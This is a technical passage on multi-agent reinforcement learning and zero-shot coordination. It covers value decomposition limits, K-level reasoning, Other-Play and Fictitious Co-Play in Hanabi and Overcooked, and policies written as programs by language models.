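The drawback is again the number of joint actions. For ten agents with five actions each, the central learner needs almost ten million values for each state. Most practical methods therefore restrict what the learner can represent, and these restrictions bring back some of the failures it was meant to prevent.

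### The XOR game

In the XOR game, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if they differ and nothing if they match. Iterated best response solves it in one turn, because whichever agent moves first picks the opposite of its partner's action. Several forms of central training can fail on this game.

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, learn a value for the whole team that is a sum of one term per agent:

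$$Q(a_1, \dots, a_n) = Q_1(a_1) + \dots + Q_n(a_n).$$

If the team's value is a sum of one term per agent, each agent can maximise its own term, and together their choices maximise the sum. Ten agents with five actions each need only 50 values per state. But no such sum fits the XOR game. If the four pairs of actions appear equally often in the data, the closest fit gives every pair a value of 0.5. The agents are then indifferent, and if both break ties by choosing the lower-numbered action, they earn nothing.

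When VDN learns a one-shot game from agents that choose their actions independently, its least-squares fit ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff against the partner's recent behaviour. Independent learners use the same ranking. So if both agents have mostly been playing 0, and 1 has the higher payoff against 0, both switch to 1, as in simultaneous best response. In the climbing game, VDN trained on random play chooses a2 with b2, worth 5, and estimates the value of the optimal pair as −9.2 instead of 11.

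QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows any combination of the agents' values as long as the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. This still can't fit the XOR game. If agent 1 values action 0 at least as highly as action 1, then when agent 2 plays 0, agent 1 playing 0 must give the team at least as high a value as agent 1 playing 1. But the actual reward is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If agent 1 instead prefers action 1, the same contradiction arises when agent 2 plays 1.

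With equal amounts of data on all four pairs, some of QMIX's closest fits give one mismatched pair its correct value of 1 and the other three pairs 1/3, and the agents then earn 1. Others have the same error but give a matching pair 2/3, the same as the mismatched pairs, and the agents choose the matching pair and earn nothing. What the agents earn therefore depends on where training starts.

Shared policies fail because, as explained earlier, two agents that follow the same policy choose different actions at most half the time. Giving the network each agent's identity as an input removes this limit. Another solution is to let agent 2's policy depend on agent 1's action. Agent 2 then has to see that action at run time or be able to work it out, for example because agent 1's policy is deterministic and both see the same state.

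### Direct comparisons

Peralez and colleagues compared their central planners with two methods in which each agent learns alone. One is independent Q-learning, and the other is an actor-critic method that adjusts each agent's policy directly. The table shows total rewards in Dec-Tiger, using the best of three runs for each learning method. The last column is the reward for always listening.

| Steps | Central, one agent at a time | Central, all at once | Independent Q-learning | Independent actor-critic | Always listening |
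|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | −1.30 | −0.78 | −20 |
| 20 | 30.37 | 30.37 | −14.61 | −25.08 | −40 |
| 40 | 67.09 | 67.09 | −50.72 | −62.23 | −80 |
| 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | −165.42 | −184.71 | −200 |

Over 100 steps, the independent learners did little better than agents that never open a door. In the easier Recycling problem with ten steps, both independent methods earned 31.48, close to the planners' 31.86.

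In 2026, You and colleagues tested all three types of method on the same tasks: independent Q-learning, MAPPO (trained centrally) and IDPP (their planner based on iterated best response). In route-finding on a 4×4 grid with eight uncertain roads, independent Q-learning earned 696, MAPPO 543 and IDPP 868. In delivering three boxes on a 4×4 grid, they earned 205, 189 and 268. On the largest route-finding task, MAPPO earned 253 and IDPP 873.

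IDPP did better partly because it had an exact model of each task, while the learners had only 10,000 episodes of experience. The comparison between the two learning methods is fairer, and independent Q-learning beat MAPPO on most tasks. You et al. found that both usually completed the task, but MAPPO took longer routes, which discounting penalises. They suggest that Q-learning may suit problems with a small number of discrete actions. Central training therefore didn't help here, though two-agent grid tasks are weak evidence about larger teams.

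### The approaches side by side

The costs in the table are for ten agents with five actions each where a number is given.

| Approach | Information needed | Cost | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | Partners' current policies, or experience with partners that hold still | 50 options per round in each state, but possibly many rounds | Reward never falls with exact best responses; ends at a Nash equilibrium | Stops at a poor equilibrium |
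| Agent-by-agent rollout | Current state, a simulator and earlier agents' choices | 50 options per step | No worse than the base policy | Can't improve a base policy that is already an equilibrium |
| Central planner that sees the state | Full model, and the state during play | 9,765,625 joint actions in each state | Team optimum | Too many joint actions |
| Exact Dec-POMDP solver | Full model before play | Double-exponential in the number of steps, at worst | Best policy for separate observations | Runs out of memory, often within about ten steps |
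| Central planner that chooses one agent's rule at a time | Full model before play | Polynomial in a summary that can grow exponentially | Near-optimal with unlimited time | Stops early with no proof of how close it is |
| Independent learning | Each agent's own observations and the reward | Five options per agent | An equilibrium under special conditions, such as long phases or small steps | Partners change during learning; agents prefer safe actions |
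| Value decomposition (VDN, QMIX) | Pooled experience during training | 50 values per state, plus the network that combines them in QMIX | Separate choices match the learned team optimum | The learned values can't fit games like XOR |
| Central value estimates with simultaneous updates (MAPPO) | State or pooled observations during training | One policy update per agent from each batch | None for the joint update | Changes that help separately clash when combined |

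## Do agents trained this way coordinate with a new partner?

Suppose two teams learn the matching game separately. One settles on action 1, the other on action 2, and each earns the full 10. If an agent from the first team then plays with an agent from the second, they earn nothing, even though each plays a best response to the partner it trained with. Neither a best response to one partner nor a team optimum guarantees coordination with a new partner.

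Researchers measure the problem by comparing two scores. Let $\pi$ and $\rho$ be the joint policies from two separate training runs. The self-play score of a run is what its own agents earn together, $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. The cross-play score mixes the runs, which Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write as

$$\text{XP}(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(\pi_1, \rho_2) + J(\rho_1, \pi_2)\big).$$

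If runs of the matching game settle on each of the two conventions equally often, the average self-play score is 10 and the average cross-play score is 5.

"Self-play" is also the name of a training method in which a learner plays with copies of itself. Most of the experiments below start from that method rather than from turn-taking. When self-play converges, it also ends at a Nash equilibrium, so it has the same weakness.

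### The gap in Hanabi

The usual test is Hanabi, a card game in which the players together build five stacks of cards, one per colour, for at most 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a given colour or number, and they can also infer information from a partner's actions.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 models with a strong self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds each. Every pair of models then played 10,000 games. Models scored 23.97 on average with the partner from their own training run and 2.52 with a partner from another run. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

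The gap between self-play and cross-play scores varies a lot with the training method. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.53 in self-play and 15.63 in cross-play for agents trained with plain independent policy gradients. A bonus for keeping choices random during training raised cross-play to 24.43, almost closing the gap. But when these agents played with bots trained on human games, they scored 11.64, below the plain agents' 13.60. Separate runs of one method can agree on a convention that other players don't use.

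### Giving every run the same start

The result of iterated best response depends on the starting policy, so separate runs might agree if they all started from the same one. In the climbing game, for example, agents that started from random play and learned in turn reached the equilibrium worth 7 whichever agent learned first. Agents from two separate runs would therefore coordinate with each other, though not at the optimum.

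In K-level reasoning, a concept from behavioural game theory, a level-0 player chooses uniformly among the legal moves. Level 1 is a best response to level 0, level 2 to level 1, and so on. In principle, the top level depends only on level 0, which everyone can know in advance.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains why the level-0 player should act at random. A random player's hints are true, because the rules require it, but its choice of hint reveals nothing more. Level 1 therefore learns to act only on the facts the game discloses, and higher levels build on that instead of a private code.

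Hu and colleagues had trained the levels one after another in Hanabi, as the definition suggests, and found that cross-play stayed poor. Cui and colleagues compared that procedure with training all five levels at once, regularly giving each level the latest version of the level below. They ran each procedure five times.

| | One level after another | All levels at once |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 with its own run's level 4 | 22.77 | 23.47 |
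| Level 5 with another run's level 4 | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Games lost outright with another run's level 4 | 19.8% | 0.6% |
| Level 5 with another run's level 5 | 17.17 | 22.14 |

Each level is frozen with arbitrary quirks from its own training. The next level learns to exploit them and develops new quirks, which the level above learns to exploit in turn. When paired with a partner from another training run, the sequentially trained agents often played cards that ended the game. In over 90% of those cases, they had assigned the move a positive value. They were in situations their training had never covered.

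When all levels train together, the partner starts out nearly random and becomes more predictable as it learns, so the learner meets a wider range of situations and can infer less from any single move. For example, if an early version of the partner always hints at colour in a given situation and a later version always hints at number, the choice of hint tells the learner little. Cui and colleagues checked this by training a model to infer hidden information from level-1 play. It did worse on play from snapshots taken throughout training than on play from the final policy alone. A changing partner makes independent learning unreliable, but here it helps by keeping an agent from fitting one partner too closely.

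They also trained an agent alongside the hierarchy as a best response to all its levels, with most weight on the top two. Its cross-play score was 23.29. It scored 16.59 with a bot trained to imitate people using about 209,000 games from a website. That was the best result with the bot among the methods they compared, but far below the agent's cross-play score.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Starting from the same policy doesn't help agents coordinate when several actions are exactly equally good. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. With a random partner, each of the nine gives an average reward of 0.1 and the tenth gives 0.09. A level-1 player therefore picks one of the nine arbitrarily, and every higher level copies it. Agents from two separate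 training runs choose the same lever one time in nine, so their average reward is 0.11.

The better choice is the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that strangers can single out. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds it by changing the training objective to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings of states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged. During training, a random relabelling scrambles the partner's choices. For example, if both agents aim for the third lever, the scrambled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine interchangeable levers, so the policy's expected payoff is 0.11. No relabelling moves the tenth lever, so the expected payoff when both agents aim for it is 0.9. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers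 both use Other-Play, neither can expect to do better by switching to a different learning rule.

Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 permutations of its five colours, and Other-Play gives each agent its own permutation in every training game. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 for agents that also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

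Other-Play needs someone to supply the symmetries, and it removes only the conventions that a symmetry relates to one another. Two different codes that both treat all colours alike can survive. One Other-Play agent in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The Other-Play agent that Cui and colleagues trained scored just 8.55 in their tests with the bot that imitates people. K-level reasoning limits private codes in Hanabi without anyone listing symmetries, but it fails on the lever game, which Other-Play handles.

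A method of this kind should also work when different programmers implement it. Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game, in 22 versions that differed in details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule. They discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with their own partners. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. However, one team wrote all the versions, and those written by independent programmers might differ more.

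### Replying to a model of people

If the new partner will be a person, an agent can learn a best response to a model of how people play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tried this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with that network as its partner.

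Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained on the human model earned more than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better self-play agent in the other two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant. The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and waited there while their human partner filled the bottom one.

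Errors in the human model reduced the benefit. The two kitchens without a gain were those where the imitator played poorly, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong behaviour. A planning algorithm was even more sensitive to such errors. It did well with the exact model of its simulated partner, but got stuck in loops with a model fitted to the other half of the recorded games.

The model also never learns, whereas people do. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, since people worked out the self-play agents' habits and moved out of their way.

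### Replying to many partners

An agent can also train with a varied pool of partners, in the hope that one of them resembles its next partner. Suppose a pair plays the matching game ten times in a row, and half the pool always plays 1 while the other half always plays 2. A best response is to guess in the first round and then copy the partner, which earns 95 out of 100 on average. The agent's policy must depend on its partner's earlier moves, so a single best response to the pool contains a reply to each partner in it.

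Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed, and save each one at the start, at the point where it earns half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 policies and train a new agent as a best response to partners drawn from them at random.

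Partners trained from different seeds have different conventions, and versions saved during training have different levels of skill. When paired with a bot that imitates people in Overcooked, the agent made 10.6 deliveries per game after training with the full pool, but only 4.7 after training with just the finished partners.

In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with self-play agents or with a version of Carroll and colleagues' human-model agent, and participants preferred it to both. Strouse and colleagues built their version of the human-model agent with about a third as much recorded play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues had used, but their models imitating human players played about as well overall as the earlier ones.

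The pool contains only the behavior of self-play agents, which doesn't reflect everything people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish, so every partner in the pool cooks it. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool spoils it.

### When both partners adapt

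A policy that copies its partner works well with a partner who never changes. Two copiers that start on different actions swap actions forever, as in simultaneous best response. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) reports a version of this deadlock in a simulated manufacturing task, where each agent waited for the other to commit. A copier also settles for whatever its partner does first, even if the partner could have followed a better convention.

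To address this, they add a layer to the hierarchy. They first train partners with one fixed convention each, then partners that can adapt to some conventions but not all. The final agent is a best response to both groups. It learns to try a valuable convention first and to adapt if its partner doesn't follow.

Sriraman and colleagues tested an agent in a repeated matching game where each convention had a different value. With adaptive partners, it scored 52.6 on a normalised scale, compared with 24.0 for Fictitious Co-Play. With fixed partners, it scored slightly lower than Fictitious Co-Play, 36.6 against 37.4, because it spent three to six rounds testing a partner that never changed. They tested only simulated partners and small sets of conventions.

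Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that an agent can learn to identify its partner during a single episode. Their agents are sequence models, which choose each action from the whole history of the episode. They trained on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma without being told which kind of opponent they faced. Half the time it was another learner, and half the time it was a simple player with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Agents trained against only the simple players learned to recognise an opponent's strategy and switch to the best response within the episode, with no change to the network's weights. Weis and colleagues call this an in-context best response.

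In the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game, each player can gain at the other's expense. An opponent can extort an agent that always best-responds by behaving so that the agent's best reply is to cooperate on unfair terms. When two learners tried to extort each other, both ended up cooperating. Agents that knew their opponent's identity from the start, or that trained only against another learner, ended in mutual defection.

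In a team with a shared reward, no agent can profit from extortion, so this route to cooperation does not exist there. An agent that steers a best-responding teammate towards a better convention raises the reward of both. The ability to recognise a partner and respond to it within the episode might carry over.

The evidence from a shared-reward game is discouraging so far. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two existing methods in OvercookedV2, a harder version of the cooking game in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The partner never changed during a test. Both methods often scored below agents that acted at random, and they didn't improve as they gained experience with a partner. These methods learn by imitating recorded play, whereas Weis and colleagues' agents learned by playing a game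 with only two actions. The failure could therefore come from the method or from the difficulty of the task.

### Programs written by language models

Chirra and colleagues instead had language models write the policies as computer programs. Each model had two hours to write a program, test it by pairing it with a copy of itself, and revise it. The researchers told the models to write programs that would work with independently written partners. The table gives average scores over six OvercookedV2 kitchens, where wrong deliveries lose points.

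| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

When the models were instead instructed to maximize their self-play score, the gap between self-play and cross-play reappeared and was larger for the more capable models. The gap therefore depends on the objective as well as the model's ability.

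Shared training data may also act as a common starting point, like level 0 in K-level reasoning. Chirra and colleagues doubt that the models had memorised solutions, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and programs by different models also worked together in two newly designed ones.

In Hanabi, the programs were weaker than neural networks, with cross-play scores of about 19 to 21 for the best models. Chirra and colleagues then combined the two by giving GPT-6 Astra a written description of conventions that human players use, having it write a program, and training a neural network in self-play with a penalty for departing from that program's moves. The network scored 24.14 in cross-play and 21.75 with bots trained on human games, compared with 19.70 for the best earlier method. They did not test it with people.
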